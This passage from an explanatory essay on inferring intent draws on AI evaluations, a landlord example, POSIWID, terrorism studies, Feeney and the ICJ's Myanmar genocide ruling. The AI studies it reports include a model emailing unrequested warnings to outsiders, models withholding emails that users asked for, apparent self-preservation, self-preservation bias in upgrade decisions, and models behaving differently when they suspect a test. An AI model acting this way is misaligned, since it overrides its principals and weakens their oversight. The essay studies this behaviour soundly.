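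It could have had several reasons. It might have objected to the surveillance, worried about the law or wanted to protect the investors. Aditya and Gerson therefore changed the documents and counted the warnings again:

| Change to the documents | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| The customer monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
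| The review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review says everything is legal | 56% |
| The country is Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several of the model's possible reasons removed together | 19% |
| The same reasons removed, and the country is Sweden | 3% |

The surveillance of people mattered most, but the model evidently had other reasons too. The last two rows show why testing one reason at a time is risky. Moving the company to Sweden made no clear difference by itself, because the model still had plenty of other reasons to warn people. When most of those were gone, the same move removed nearly all the remaining warnings.

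The warnings also depended on who would receive the email. The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, but a reporter in 29% and a regulator in 23%. If it had mainly wanted someone to stop the surveillance, we would expect it to warn the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson think it was trying to protect people who were about to make a financial decision.

They checked what their changes had altered by having the model, in one version, write a note explaining each edit. When the customer monitored vehicles instead of people, the share of notes that gave ethical reasons fell from 84% to 26%, so the change did roughly what they intended.

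Other results were less clear. In a similar scenario about people forced to move, a general statement that everything was legal cut the warnings from 62% to 33%. A statement that cited particular laws cut them only to 46%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Since two versions of the same reassurance gave such different results, we shouldn't read much into a difference of a few percentage points.

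Sometimes changing the circumstances removes all sign of the suspected motive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself until the researchers clarified which of its instructions took priority.

#### Whether the action would work

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 23 language models, 11 scenarios and 628,653 runs. Each scenario gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as not sending an email that a user had asked for. The researchers varied 12 circumstances independently, including whether the action would achieve its apparent purpose.

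If the models had been acting for that purpose, they should have stopped when the action became pointless, but this change made little difference to their behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models were responding more to striking features of the scenario than to the consequences of their actions.

They are cautious about it, because they didn't measure whether the models had realised that the action was pointless. The clues were often subtle, whereas some of the other circumstances took up several paragraphs. The models may have missed the clues, like the cook who hadn't noticed the empty kettle. Some models also said they thought they were being tested, so they might behave differently in ordinary use.

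Järviniemi and colleagues also describe an easy mistake to make in such experiments. At first the models hardly ever misbehaved, so the researchers had to rewrite the scenarios until they did. If someone keeps rewriting a scenario in which the model faces replacement, and stops when it misbehaves, they have chosen the wording for its results with the threat in place. If the model then misbehaves less without the threat, some of the difference may be luck. To reduce this problem, the researchers tried out their changes on randomly selected versions of each scenario.

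The neighbour could make a similar mistake. If he became suspicious only because two tenants left in the same month, most other months will have fewer departures, whatever the landlord does.

#### Three drivers

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, combines changed circumstances with a measure of effort. Let *P* be the probability of an effect given how the agent behaves. Let *P*max and *P*min be the highest and lowest probabilities that the agent could have brought about. The agent's score is

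(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

A score of 1 means the agent made the effect as likely as it could, and 0 means the agent made the effect as unlikely as it could. The difference between *P*max and *P*min shows how much influence the agent had. If this difference is small, the score is poor evidence of anything.

Cano Córdoba simulated a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the driver's view. The driver scored 0.73, but could have changed the probability of a collision by only 0.18 on average. So he reran the scene with a less slippery road, a clearer view or a bolder pedestrian, which gave the driver more control.

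He did this with three drivers: one programmed to hit the pedestrian if it could, one that ignored the pedestrian, and one that was careful. They were almost impossible to tell apart in the original crash, but across all the versions they scored 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. He had written the drivers himself, so he knew the right answers, but the result still shows how much changing the circumstances can reveal.

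The score doesn't account for what the driver believes. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. It speeds up in every 30 zone, so it scores as if it intended to break the limit, even though it is trying to obey the limit. He argues that the difference hardly matters to other road users. This may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but it doesn't help us find out what the car was trying to do.

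### Ranking the evidence without an experiment

We can't repeat that January with the landlord, but his circumstances changed during the work, and his reactions to those changes can give us some of the evidence an experiment would.

A landlord who expects to be judged will try to leave the right impression, so the best evidence of his aims is whatever he can't fake without giving up what he wanted. His efforts to enlarge or reduce an effect usually rank first by that standard, followed by stopping once he has achieved the effect, trying again after a failure, and preparation. His statements about his aims rank last.

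#### Enlarging or reducing the effect

Suppose the new boiler is ready after two weeks, but the landlord tells the fitters to leave the heating off for a third week. The extra week does nothing to prevent a breakdown. Unless he had some technical reason for the delay, he probably wanted the cold or something the cold would lead to.

Failing to reduce an effect is weaker evidence of intent, and its strength depends on what the agent would have had to give up to reduce it. Suppose the landlord could have made the departures anything from 10% to 90% likely, and he made them 70% likely. His score would be 0.75. A landlord who was worried about his boiler might well get the same score if the only way to get down to 10% was to put everyone in a hotel. The score would be stronger evidence if he had turned down a free way to make the departures less likely, as with the heaters.

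A landlord who wants his tenants to leave can fake concern by offering help that he expects to be useless, such as one small heater for a large flat. He can also ask the heating fitters in person to take their time, so that there is no record of it. He can't easily fake help that works, because if he keeps the flats warm, the tenants will probably stay. An observer should therefore ask whether the help worked and whether the landlord had reason to think it would.

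#### Stopping once the effect is achieved

Suppose the landlord had also announced that he would replace all the windows in February, then cancelled the job the day after the second tenant moved out. Empty flats are easier to work on, so cancelling at that point would suggest that new windows were not his aim. The tenants' departure would serve as an unplanned guarantee test.

Ward and colleagues show the same pattern in a game where they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed that this was a good choice. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting.

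People stop for other reasons too. The landlord may have run out of money, or work on the boiler may have finished on the same day. Some aims also have no natural end, so a spiteful landlord might carry on for as long as he had tenants.

He could fake this evidence by going ahead with the windows anyway. That would be convincing but expensive, so he might prefer to cancel a few months later and blame the price of glass.

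#### Trying again after a failure

If the tenants put up with the cold and the landlord then starts another disruptive job, fear of a breakdown can't explain the second job, because he already has a new boiler. A second attempt is more revealing when it uses a different method, because the two attempts then share fewer effects. For example, noisy building work followed by an offer of money to leave would be hard to explain as maintenance.

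Cano Córdoba describes commitment as making a strong effort until the effect is nearly certain or too unlikely to be worth pursuing. An agent who gives up may therefore have wanted the effect very much but decided it was hopeless, and an agent who succeeds the first time has no reason to try again. So the lack of a second attempt is only weak evidence that the agent didn't intend the effect.

Old buildings also need a lot of work, and a suspicious observer can see any two repairs as parts of one plan. This is one reason to rank further attempts below stopping as evidence of an aim. Further attempts are also easier to disguise, because the landlord can wait a year or leave the next one to a managing agent. This delays him but doesn't require him to give up his aim.

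#### Preparation

Preparing for an effect is good evidence that someone foresaw it, but weaker evidence that they intended it, because people also prepare for side effects. Bell might ask what his flats would fetch because he expected two tenants to leave and needed to plan for it. Preparations that make an effect more likely are better evidence of an aim than preparations for dealing with it. If Bell had asked a solicitor how many days without heating would allow his tenants to end their leases early, that would be much stronger evidence that he intended them to leave.

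Even then, what he did with the answer matters. The terror bomber needs to know when the children will be in school, but a pilot who wanted to spare them would ask the same question. A landlord who learned that tenants could leave after 14 days might have used that information to keep the work to 13.

Preparation is fairly easy to hide. The landlord can make the same enquiry about every flat so that it looks routine, ask a friend to make it, or do the planning in his head, and none of this makes the plan much less likely to work.

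#### The agent's own statements

Making a false statement takes the least effort of all, but what the landlord said can still be useful evidence, depending on when he said it and who he expected to hear it. A text to his brother in December saying that the cold should drive those two out would be strong evidence of his aim, although he might have been joking. An email to himself about his fears for the boiler would be much weaker evidence, because a landlord who expected trouble might write one to create a record in his favour.

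People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons, and language models' statements can be misleading too. When Aditya and Gerson's model had to explain its edits, its explanations included protecting investors in every case where it had added a warning, and legal compliance in 97%. They included ethics in 84%, although the ethical content had the largest effect on what the model did. When the model had to rank its five main reasons instead, human rights most often came first, which fits the experiments better. Asking someone to choose between reasons may therefore be more useful than letting them list as many as they like.

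It also helps to have actions to compare with an agent's words. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model which only holds conversations takes no such actions, so if it contradicts itself, we have no obvious way to tell which statement it believes.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model decides twice whether a software upgrade should go ahead, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The facts are the same both times, so if the decision changes, the model's role probably influenced it. The test doesn't depend on what the model says about its motives, since training may have taught it to deny some of them.

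We could look for something similar in the landlord's case. Suppose his sister owns a block with an equally old boiler, and all her tenants pay the full market rent. If he advised her that autumn to wait until June, he would need to explain why he didn't wait himself.

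## Inferring the aims of groups and institutions

Suppose the block of flats belongs to a company with five directors, who vote three to two to replace the boiler in January. Of the three in favour, one wants the tenants out, one fears a breakdown and one wants the grant. The other two would rather wait until June and save on labour.

The removal test gives a strange result when applied to the company. Without the tenants' departure, the first director would change sides and the company would wait until June. It would also wait if we removed the grant or the protection against a breakdown. By this test, the company intended all three effects, although no director cared about more than one of them. But if three directors had feared a breakdown and only one had voted for June, the first director's vote would have made no difference. The company would then not have intended the departures, even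 though that director still wanted them just as before.

It is usually clearer to say which members wanted what, and whose support the decision needed.

A company can also produce a result that nobody in it planned. Perhaps the maintenance department replaces boilers every January because its budget runs out at the end of the month, and the lettings department raises the rent whenever a flat becomes vacant. Each winter a few tenants on low rents leave their cold flats, and the company's income rises. An observer who thinks of the company as one careful person will conclude that it drove the tenants out on purpose to raise the rent.

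### Merton and de Zwart on unplanned results

The sociologist Robert Merton listed reasons for such surprises in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People may not know enough to predict the result, or they may assume that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they never consider later ones. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest", and it would describe the maintenance department well. People's values may also require the action regardless of its consequences. For example, Protestants who thought it a duty to work hard and live simply became rich, which weakened their attachment to simple living. Finally, a prediction can change what people do. Merton suggested that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers helped to prevent that misery by encouraging them to organise.

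Merton also saw how hard it is to establish the purpose of an action. People sometimes claim afterwards that they planned a result, like the rider who falls off his horse and says he was dismounting. He thought purposes were easier to establish for formal organisations, because they more often write them down. These written statements are some help, but organisations usually write them for an audience.

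In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), Merton distinguished two kinds of effect that help to sustain a group: *manifest functions*, which its members intend and recognise, and *latent functions*, which they neither intend nor recognise. The Hopi, for example, held ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies did not affect the weather, but they brought scattered people together and strengthened their sense of belonging. Someone who inferred the purpose of the ceremonies from these results would not have guessed that it was to bring rain.

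These definitions leave out effects that people recognise but don't intend. In *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015), Frank de Zwart argues that social scientists came to overlook such effects by replacing Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended", as if the two meant the same.

The confusion can help either side in a dispute. An official who calls a harm an unintended consequence may be telling the truth but still give the impression that nobody foresaw it. A critic who finds a memo predicting the harm may think it proves that someone planned it. If the company's accountant told the directors two years ago that tenants leave after every January job, the directors can no longer claim to be surprised, but they may still wish the tenants would stay.

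### Stafford Beer's maxim

Some people would say the directors' wishes no longer matter once the pattern is so clear. The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined a maxim for this view in the 1970s, "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address to a Spanish university, Beer (2002) recommended starting from what a system does instead of from assumptions about anyone's good intentions. Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist’s View of POSIWID*, quotes Beer's argument that there is no point in claiming a system's purpose is something it consistently fails to do.

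Beer's own examples were half joking. A car manufacturer was slow to send his garage spare parts. He supposed the company was trying to avoid tying up money in stock, but for him as a customer it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He also lived forty miles from a mainline railway station, and concluded that the purpose of the railway was to discourage him from travelling by train. He admitted this was absurd, but thought it showed that observers impute purposes to systems, and he wasn't claiming to have found out what the railway's managers wanted.

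Many people who repeat the maxim do make that sort of claim. nelhage (2025) separates two readings of the maxim. An engineer may mean only that we should study a system's actual behaviour, for example by checking whether a program really logs a message it is supposed to log. The second reading, the only one that infers aims, treats a system's persistent harm as evidence that the people who designed or run it want that harm. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, comes close to this second reading when he recommends assuming that an institution's results are precisely what it was designed to produce. nelhage considers the first reading almost a truism and the second a useful rule of thumb that people can overuse.

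### Alexander's criticism

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in 2025 by applying it to ordinary cases. Under the maxim, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone and partly failing, and the emissions are a side effect of moving people around, but the maxim treats both results as purposes. It also implies that whenever one country defeats another, the purpose of the loser's army was to lose.

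When he looked at how people used the phrase on social media, he found that most praised it as a great insight without applying it to anything. Those who gave an example almost always took a bad effect of some institution and declared it the institution's real purpose.

Many readers replied that the maxim is about institutions that keep failing at their official purpose without anyone correcting them, and that such an institution may be succeeding at a hidden purpose. Alexander, in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, agrees that we should consider this, but points out that Iran's intelligence service has consistently failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. To predict what the service will do next, we still need to assume that it is trying to keep them out. Otherwise we would have no reason to expect it to question security staff or intercept Israeli messages.

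He makes a similar point about the hospital. Suppose its cure rate were about to rise from 66% to 70%, and someone suggested getting a doctor to start drinking again to keep it at 66%. The hospital would fire that person. This is a good argument because how an agent reacts to a chance to change an effect is much better evidence of what it intended than the size of the effect.

### Reddy's defence

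In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Reddy concedes that a hospital's failure to cure cancer or an army's failure to win a war tells us little about its purpose, because both tasks are hard. He thinks the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does works when the results come from an institution's own structure, which it could change. A civil service that rewards caution and slowness does not have rapid innovation as its purpose, even if its leaders sincerely call that their goal.

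He also argues that only individuals have goals. An institution's founders may have wanted one thing and its present leaders another, while many of the staff want promotion. An average of these would be a goal that nobody has. He therefore prefers to infer a system's purpose from how it is organised and what it reliably does. This is how we know what a thermostat is for, and what a bird's wings are for, although nobody designed the wings.

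Reddy is right that an institution often has no single goal. Incentives are also better evidence than results alone, because somebody chose them and somebody could change them. But as the wings show, his definition allows a thing to have a purpose that nobody ever had in mind, so learning its purpose doesn't tell us what anyone was trying to do. In his sense, the purpose of our company's arrangements may well be to replace low-paying tenants with higher-paying ones. We still would not know whether any director wanted that, which is what a tenant alleges when she accuses them of driving her out.

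### Where one system ends and another begins

An observer who applies the maxim has to decide what counts as the system. Alexander describes organisations in San Francisco that build shelters for homeless people, and others that try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each does roughly what it claims to do, but their efforts partly cancel out, so together they seem to form a system for keeping people homeless.

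High house prices may similarly result from homeowners who want quiet streets, environmentalists who oppose building on open land, campaigners against gentrification and foreign investors investing their savings. Someone who calls this "the system" and picks out the gains to property owners will conclude that it exists to enrich them. He could as easily have picked out the open land and concluded that the system exists to protect it. Critics on the left infer from the number of prisoners that the justice system exists to oppress minorities, while critics on the right infer from light sentences that it exists to let criminals hurt people.

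Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's readers, drew on the doctrine of double effect to suggest that it is better to ask whether the system would happily switch if it could produce the good effect without the bad one. A cancer hospital would. Alexander objects that an institution may have no single answer. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the board, the donors and the junior staff might all agree to stop paying, but the chief executive would not.

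It seems we can still ask the question despite this, as long as we ask it of the people and not the charity. Suppose the maintenance manager finds that the fitters could do all the company's boilers in June for the same price. We can then find out who supported the change, who opposed it and what reasons they gave. If the directors voted it down after reading the accountant's figures, the departures would begin to look like something they wanted.

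### Abrahms on terrorism

A government's view of a group's aims affects whether it negotiates with the group. The political scientist Max Abrahms argues in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) that governments often misread terrorist groups' aims because they infer them from the damage the groups do.

He took the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 and compared their 42 policy objectives with what happened. He counted partial successes and credited terrorism with every success, yet the groups achieved only three objectives, or 7%. Hezbollah drove foreign peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka. The study of economic sanctions that he considers most authoritative found a success rate of 34%.

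Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers both attacked military targets more often than civilians:

| Groups' main targets | All objectives | Achieved | Territorial objectives | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 14 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Civilian | 28 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last two columns matter because a government can more easily give up territory than its political system. All three successes concerned territory, and groups that mainly attacked civilians had only three territorial objectives. If the three successes had fallen at random among the eight territorial objectives, all three would have landed in the first row about 18% of the time. So these figures alone are weak evidence that attacking civilians makes a group less likely to succeed.

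Abrahms explains the pattern with correspondent inference theory. A boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and infers that she wanted quiet. In the same way, a country whose civilians have died sees fear, economic damage and lost freedoms, and infers that the attackers want to destroy its society. He calls such aims *maximalist*. A government has little reason to concede to a group that would only be satisfied by its destruction.

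The country is right that the attackers intended the deaths, which were their means of pressuring the government. But if Abrahms is right, it mistakenly treats the deaths and everything that followed from them as the attackers' ends.

#### Russia, the United States and Israel

During the first Chechen war, when Chechen guerrillas were fighting Russian soldiers, Russians preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one. In September 1999, three bombings killed 229 Russian civilians, and the Russian government blamed Chechens. After the bombings the proportions reversed, and only 15% of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. Almost twice as many mentioned aims such as killing Russians or bringing chaos. According to Abrahms, experts on Russia widely agree that the Chechens' aim hadn't changed.

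Nobody has definitively established who planted the bombs, but Abrahms's argument requires only that Russians blamed the Chechens. A more serious difficulty is that armed groups from Chechnya had invaded the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan a month earlier. The invasion was better evidence of wider ambitions than the bombings were, and it may have changed some Russians' minds.

The second case is the attack on the United States on 11 September 2001. Osama bin Laden's stated demands were mostly about American foreign policy, especially the troops in the Persian Gulf and support for Israel and certain Muslim governments. President Bush inferred other aims, which closely matched the effects of the attacks. When Americans became nervous about flying, he said the terrorists wanted them to stop flying, and when the economy shrank, he said the terrorists wanted the economy to stop. In one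 poll, only 15% of Americans agreed that their country's foreign policies were part of the reason for the attacks.

The third case is the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987. It killed 20 Israeli civilians in about three years, and only 15% of the demonstrations were violent, but 80% of Israelis thought the Palestinians' methods were mainly violent. Abrahms says the uprising's primary purpose was to persuade Israelis to end the occupation of the territories, but in a December 1990 poll, 85% of Israelis thought its purpose was to cause damage and injury.

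This case is less clear than it looks because the Palestinians were not a single agent. Abrahms himself lists the destruction of Israel as an objective of Hamas and several other Palestinian groups. Israelis who feared that aim were right about those groups, even if they were wrong about most of the people in the streets.

#### Taking stated aims at face value

Abrahms's argument that governments misread groups' aims depends on knowing what those aims were, and he relies on what the groups said. He argues that stated objectives are generally reliable because terrorism is a way of communicating demands. But a group may demand more than it expects to get, or keep some of its aims secret. He also leaves out intermediate aims such as attention and support, though he agrees that terrorism often achieves them. For example, about two years after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli athletes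 at the Munich Olympics, the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to speak.

A group may also want to provoke an overreaction. After 2001, the United States increased its troops in the Gulf fifteenfold. In Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?*, Abrahms complains that many observers then decided bin Laden had wanted this all along, although he had demanded the opposite. Abrahms argues that terrorism can never fail if a government's surrender and its overreaction both count as success.

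That is a fair objection to judging success afterwards, but it doesn't show that nobody ever tries to provoke a war. Abrahms describes al-Qaida as silent on damaging the American economy, yet in a 2004 video bin Laden boasted of bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy. Perhaps this had been his plan, or perhaps, like Merton's rider, he was claiming a result that happened to suit him. Because he made the speech three years after the attacks, it can't help us decide which is true, but documents from before the attacks would.

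#### Rival explanations and the 2012 study

Governments could also refuse concessions even when they understand what a group wants. They may think the group is too weak to be worth bargaining with, fear that giving in will encourage others, or simply be angry. Abrahms accepts that the United States would never have handed over a region as important as the Gulf, whatever it thought bin Laden wanted. He replies that if Americans had believed bin Laden's stated grievances, they would probably not have chosen policies that made those grievances worse. Failure may also lead to attacks on civilians, rather than result from them, if groups turn to civilians because they are losing or can't reach military targets.

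In *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012), Abrahms compared 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups. Campaigns against civilians were significantly less successful at winning concessions than campaigns against military targets, even after he controlled for other tactical differences. The larger sample strengthens the evidence that terrorism fails, since the earlier successes had come from only two groups. But the study gives less support to his explanation for that failure, because it measures whether governments made concessions, not what they thought the attackers wanted.

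Abrahms has also inferred aims from failure. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), he argued that people who join terrorist groups mostly want comradeship, citing as part of his evidence that the groups carry on for decades without achieving their political objectives. This reasoning resembles Beer's remark about systems that consistently fail. The conclusion seems to conflict with Abrahms's earlier trust in stated objectives, but the two are compatible if leaders want a policy changed and recruits want comradeship, which is quite possible.

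### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Courts sometimes have to attribute a purpose to a whole legislature, as international courts do to a state accused of genocide. When a law treats everyone alike on paper but harms one race or sex more than others, the unequal harm alone does not make it invalid under the US Constitution. The challenger also has to show a discriminatory purpose.

Helen Feeney, a Massachusetts state employee, got the second-highest score on a 1971 exam for a better state job, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. State law placed every veteran who passed ahead of all nonveterans, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men.

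In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to reverse a lower court's decision for Feeney. The lower court had reasoned that the harm to women was too inevitable to have been unintended, much like the old English presumption that people intend the natural consequences of their acts. Justice Stewart's opinion accepted that the legislature must have known that most veterans were men. But it held that the legislature had a discriminatory purpose only if it chose or reaffirmed the law at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

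Two years earlier, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Court had listed the kinds of evidence that can reveal such a purpose. The village, a suburb of Chicago, had refused to rezone land for a racially mixed housing development. The Court found too little evidence of a racial motive, because the village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its usual procedure. The justices thought the case would have been different if the village had changed the zoning as soon as it heard about the development.

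That opinion also dealt with mixed motives. If the challenger proves that race was part of the reason for a decision, the officials can still win by proving they would have made the same decision without it. This works like the removal test, with the burden of proof on the officials.

Here is the Court's list, applied to the facts of *Feeney*:

| Kind of evidence | In Feeney's case |
|---|---|
| The effect of the decision | The law gave a large advantage to a group that was almost entirely male |
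| Historical background | Massachusetts had favoured veterans since 1884, and military rules had kept most women from becoming veterans |
| The events leading up to it | There was no sign that the state had introduced the preference in response to women seeking better jobs |
| Departures from the usual procedure or standards | The legislature followed its usual procedure, although most other states gave veterans a weaker preference |
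| What the decision-makers said and wrote | The law included women who had served, and an amendment in 1943 added women's auxiliary units |

The effect is less one-sided than the first row suggests. Justice Stevens noted that the law disadvantaged nearly 1.9 million men who weren't veterans, as well as almost 3 million women. The law would have been a clumsy way to favour men. The 1943 amendment is better evidence, since a legislature that wanted to keep women out of good jobs had no reason to give some of them priority.

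Justice Marshall disagreed. He pointed out that legislators often act for several reasons, so wanting to help veterans didn't rule out wanting to hold women back. The state could have given veterans a few extra marks, as others did. And until 1971 it had exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, which in practice meant low-paid clerical work.

The exemption shows that somebody had thought about what the preference would do to women, but it is hard to interpret because it both let more women into the civil service and helped to keep them in its worst jobs. Comparing the law with the alternative of giving veterans a few extra marks doesn't settle the question either, because the stronger preference did more for veterans and more harm to everyone else. Both effects remain possible aims, as the cold and the departures did for the landlord.

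Marshall would have required the state to prove that sex played no part in its choice. The majority was probably right that the legislature was trying to help veterans, but Marshall's rule has some merit, because the state could find out why it had kept the law far more easily than Feeney could.

The "because of" test also misses unfairness that has nothing to do with aims. Suppose the legislators would have repealed the preference within a year if it had kept most men out of the better jobs, and they left it alone only because it mostly kept out women. They would still have passed it to help veterans, in spite of the harm to women, so Feeney would still have lost.

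## How the International Court of Justice inferred intent in the Myanmar case

In *Feeney*, American judges asked whether legislators had acted because of a harm or in spite of it. International judges face much the same question when one state accuses another of genocide. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. It had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide.

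In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice used the elimination method on a large scale and with a very high standard of proof. The majority reviewed the evidence that Myanmar's forces had wanted to destroy the Rohingya, then considered whether any other aim could explain the forces' actions.

### Intent to destroy a group

The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists several acts, including killing members of a group and causing them serious harm. They are genocide only if someone commits them "with the intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group (quoted in Akin, *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026).

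Genocide requires one state of mind for the killing and another for the destruction of the group. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court counted a killing as intentional if the killer meant to cause death or knew that death was likely. This rule is looser than the virtual certainty test in English murder law, and the tactical bomber's raid would satisfy it. The killing doesn't have to break the laws of war, as the lawyer Marko Milanovic notes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). But the killer must be trying to destroy the group, and foreseeing its destruction isn't enough.

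Suppose an army shells a port, knowing that the shells will kill most of a small ethnic group that lives only there. If the army would have shelled the port just as readily had the group moved away, it wasn't trying to destroy the group, though it may still have committed a serious war crime.

An army can also intend to destroy a people as a means to another goal. It might think they will always shelter rebels, and set out to destroy them to win the war, just as the terror bomber kills civilians to win.

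### The 2007 and 2015 judgments

The Court had dealt with this question in two earlier cases about the wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it required "fully conclusive" evidence and said that a pattern of conduct could prove the intent to destroy only if it pointed to nothing else. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), it explained that this meant the intent must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ*, 2026).

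The word "reasonably" matters because any behaviour fits some strange set of goals, like those of the landlord who gets everything backwards. Judges who had to exclude every conceivable aim could therefore never find intent. If they have to exclude only the reasonable ones, they must decide which those are, and neither judgment included a figure for how improbable an aim must be before they can ignore it.

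In the Bosnian case, the Court found genocidal intent at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 people, mostly Muslim men and boys, in July 1995. It was not convinced that killings elsewhere in Bosnia were committed with the same intent. It held that Serbia was not responsible for the acts of the forces at Srebrenica, but was responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to cooperate in punishing it. In the Croatian case, the Court found that both sides had committed serious crimes, but that neither had proved the other's intent to destroy.

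Both judgments distinguished destroying a group from driving it out. Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal "Intent to Destroy"*, explains that the Court took "destroy" in the Convention to mean physical or biological destruction. If the evidence shows only that an army forced people across a border without caring whether they lived or died on the other side, the army is guilty of ethnic cleansing but not of genocide.

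### The evidence against Myanmar

On 25 August 2017, an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA) attacked at least 30 security posts in northern Rakhine State, where about 815,000 Rohingya lived. Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations the same day. The Court accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 Rohingya died, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Nearly 400 villages, about 40% of those in the area, were partly or wholly destroyed, according to dpa-AFX's *Top UN Court Finds Myanmar Guilty Of Genocide Against Rohingya*.

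Roughly 86% of the Rohingya fled and a little over 1% died. An observer with only these totals would probably guess that the army wanted them to leave. To find an intent to destroy them, the Court had to look at how the army had behaved.

The Court used reports by United Nations investigators, witness statements and satellite images. Myanmar had refused to let investigators in, so the Court allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", as quoted by Akin, on matters that Myanmar controlled. The Gambia, which had brought the case, still had to prove it. Before the judgment, Just Security's series on the case, *Proving Genocide*, had explained that Myanmar had no duty to prove it had some other aim, but ran a higher risk of losing if it didn't explain the evidence.

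The Court sorted the signs of intent into four groups:

1. The general context, which included discrimination, hate speech, earlier military operations and the forced displacement of the Rohingya.
2. Selective targeting. The army picked out Rohingya villages and victims, and after it burned and razed the villages, other communities settled there.
3. Sexual violence and attacks on children, which the Court described as violating the foundations of the group.
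4. The scale of the operations and how systematic they were.

The Court used discrimination and displacement, which are not on the Convention's list of genocidal acts, as evidence of the aim behind the acts that are listed. This seems right in principle. Charging a tenant a low rent isn't wrong, but it helps explain why a landlord might want her to leave.

### The three rival aims

The Court considered whether the army might have been fighting insurgents, punishing the Rohingya or driving them out.

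The Court accepted that ARSA had attacked the posts and that there was credible evidence of its violence against civilians. But *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026) quotes the Court's finding that much of what the army did was "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". Soldiers executed men and boys, raped women, attacked families as they fled and systematically burned villages. Milanovic adds that the army already had the vast majority of its victims in its power. So, unlike the tactical bomber, the army couldn't explain most of the deaths as a side effect of attacks on fighters.

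Punishment is harder to exclude as an explanation, because a commander who wanted revenge for the attacks might well order executions and burn houses. The Court's answer was about the degree of violence. NPR's *Top UN court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) quotes the Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, as saying that the army's actions went "well beyond what would be required to punish the population". But it is hard to say how much violence punishment requires, and an angry army may use far more than that.

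Forced displacement is the most serious rival explanation, because it fits the totals so well. According to another article in Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), Myanmar had argued earlier in the case that the evidence allowed a reasonable inference of an intent to deport the Rohingya rather than destroy them. Its position seemed to have changed by the hearings of January 2026. The deportation argument is an awkward defence for a government, since deporting a population is also a crime.

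According to *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel’s Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026), the majority thought the way the army drove people out was itself evidence of an intent to destroy them, particularly because soldiers attacked people who were already fleeing. An army that only wants people gone has little reason to shoot at them on their way to the border. The burned villages are weaker evidence of this intent, because burning a village and settling other people on the land makes it hard for the Rohingya to come back, which someone who only wanted to expel them would also want.

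The next table is a rough assessment of how well each rival aim explains the main evidence:

| Evidence | Fighting insurgents | Punishment | Forced displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers executed men and boys | Partly, if they took them for fighters | Well | Partly, as a way to frighten the rest |
| They raped women | Badly | Well | Partly, for the same reason |
| They killed infants | Badly | Partly | Partly |
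| They attacked people who were fleeing | Badly | Well | Badly |
| They burned villages | Partly | Well | Well |
| Other communities settled on the land | Badly | Badly | Well |

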